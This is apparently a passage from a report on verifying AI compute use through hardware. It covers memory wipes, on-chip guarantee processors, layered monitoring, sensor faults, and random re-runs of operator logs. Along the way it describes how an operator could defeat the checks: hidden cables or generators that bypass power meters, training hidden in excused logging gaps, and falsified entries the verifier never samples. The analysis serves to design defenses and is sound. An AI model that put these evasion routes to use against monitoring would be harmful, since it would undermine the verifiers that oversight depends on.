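Wipes work together with limits on communication. If only 100 kilobytes a second can enter a server rack unchecked, the operator needs about 8.3 hours (c in the usable-share formula) to reload a hidden 3-gigabyte model after each wipe. Daily wipes would leave the operator 65% of its time, and wipes every eight hours would leave none. If each wipe took 43 minutes, wiping every eight hours would take up 9% of an honest operator's time. The target of a few minutes is for much smaller models, such as a 5-megabyte model that the operator could reload in 50 seconds. Erasing a rack also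 achieves little if hidden data can survive on its disks. To reliably remove a 1-gigabyte model, a wipe must cover more than 99.99% of the memory.

### Who should keep the record

*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) proposes a device called a flexHEG, which keeps records using a "guarantee processor" next to the AI chip. This processor can read all data entering and leaving the chip, as well as part of the chip's internal state. The processor and chip sit inside a tamper-proof enclosure, and an attempt to open it erases the signing key. The guarantee processors on many chips can combine their records into one signed claim, for example that nobody has ever trained a model above a certain size on those chips, without revealing the exact amount of computation.

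This design could provide the most detailed records while keeping code and data private. Petrie and his co-authors are confident that some version is feasible, but expect early ones to compromise on security. Baker and colleagues are wary of relying on security features inside AI chips, citing Intel's count of 55 vulnerabilities found in 2024 in security technologies from Intel and AMD. Hardware flaws usually can't be fixed later, and replacing 4 million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion.

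Separate instruments remove the need to trust the AI chip. Designers can also keep them simple and optimize them for security instead of speed. But the instruments provide only indirect evidence, and one sensor per chip would mean millions of devices. One sensor per rack would be cheaper but less precise. Baker and colleagues therefore think such instruments are most suitable while a small fraction of undeclared computing is tolerable. The tolerable fraction will shrink as algorithms improve.

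They prefer several largely independent layers. Besides on-chip features, network taps and analog sensors, they propose whistleblower programs, interviews with staff, and national intelligence. Each complete layer should be able to expose a violation by itself. The human layers need little new technology. Large projects also have many potential witnesses, with 287 contributors listed in the published credits for GPT-4 and 1,254 for Gemini. Witnesses may also expose attempts to defeat the hardware, since someone has to design the attack or alter the chips. However, a state could restrict a secret project to a small, closely watched group, and automation could reduce the number of people it needs.

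The case for using several layers seems strongest, as long as they don't share a weakness. If three layers each miss 30% of violations independently, only 2.7% of violations get past all three. But one successful attack could defeat all three if they rely on the same clock or trusted cluster.

### What continuous monitoring costs

The log is cheap to store. At 200 bytes per chip per minute, 100,000 chips would produce about 10 terabytes a year. The evidence needed to check the log is more sensitive, because a verifier re-running work needs the models, training data and sometimes customers' prompts. Baker and colleagues expect storing this evidence to cost little but raise confidentiality concerns. They suggest that the verifier supply and protect the trusted cluster's computers, while the operator controls what information leaves the cluster.

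Cryptographic proofs could replace re-running without revealing the data, but they are much slower. Xia, Xu and Wang (2026), in *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI*, cite a system that takes two to four minutes to prove one step of fine-tuning (further training of an existing model), about a thousand times as long as the step itself. Such a proof also covers only the job that the operator declared.

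Faults are a bigger problem for continuous records, because every gap raises an alarm. If each of 100,000 chips had a sensor that failed once in ten years on average, about 27 sensors would fail every day. If the verifier excused missing records for 0.5% of chip-time, an operator with that many H100s could use the unrecorded time for up to 1.6 × 10^25 FLOP of undeclared training a year. Adding a second sensor to every chip would be safer than excusing gaps. If repairs took a day and failures were independent, both sensors on the same chip would be out together only about five times a year across all the chips. However, a power cut or a bad software update could still disable both at once.

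Sensors also need physical protection. An operator might bypass a power meter with a hidden cable or an unmetered generator, and the meter's record would then have no gaps but would omit that power. Baker and colleagues suggest inspections, tamper-evident cameras, and comparing the meter's readings with the building's cooling and heat output. The operator needs protection too, because a sensor could contain hidden equipment for spying or sabotage. The operator could take apart a random sample of the sensors to check for this, and inspectors could read the others on site instead of connecting them to the internet.

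### Random checks of a continuous log

It is impractical for a verifier to re-run everything, and a random sample is enough. The operator in *A system overview* commits to its records before the verifier draws the sample, as with the nuclear inspectors' mailbox. The records can identify each use of a model, the chip it ran on, and when it ran.

Suppose that undeclared training takes up 1% of the chip-time that an operator declares as permitted work. With live spot checks alone, the verifier needs about 300 for a 95% chance of catching it, and the operator must not get useful notice of any of them. With a complete log, the operator has to record the training under a false entry, which a random re-run can expose. The verifier still needs about 300 re-runs, but it can do them weeks later and in batches, because the operator can no longer change its account. The log has to be complete because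 re-runs can't find training that was left out of it.

The combination works best against large training runs, because hiding one requires many false entries. It is much weaker against a violation that requires only one, such as a single transfer of a finished model. The verifier must also be able to repeat the recorded work. Permitted scientific programs may need a different test, and a chip recorded as idle has no job to re-run, so the verifier has to compare that entry with the power record.

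Sampling offers a verifier little benefit if a detector can examine every reading accurately without much computation. Random checks alone may be better when even a basic continuous check would slow the chips too much, as with Monfared and colleagues' memory challenges. Otherwise, the verifier can run simple tests on the whole log and reserve re-runs for a small part of it. It could re-run more of the entries that look unusual, provided that it also samples the rest, because an operator that knew ordinary-looking entries were never re-run could safely falsify them.
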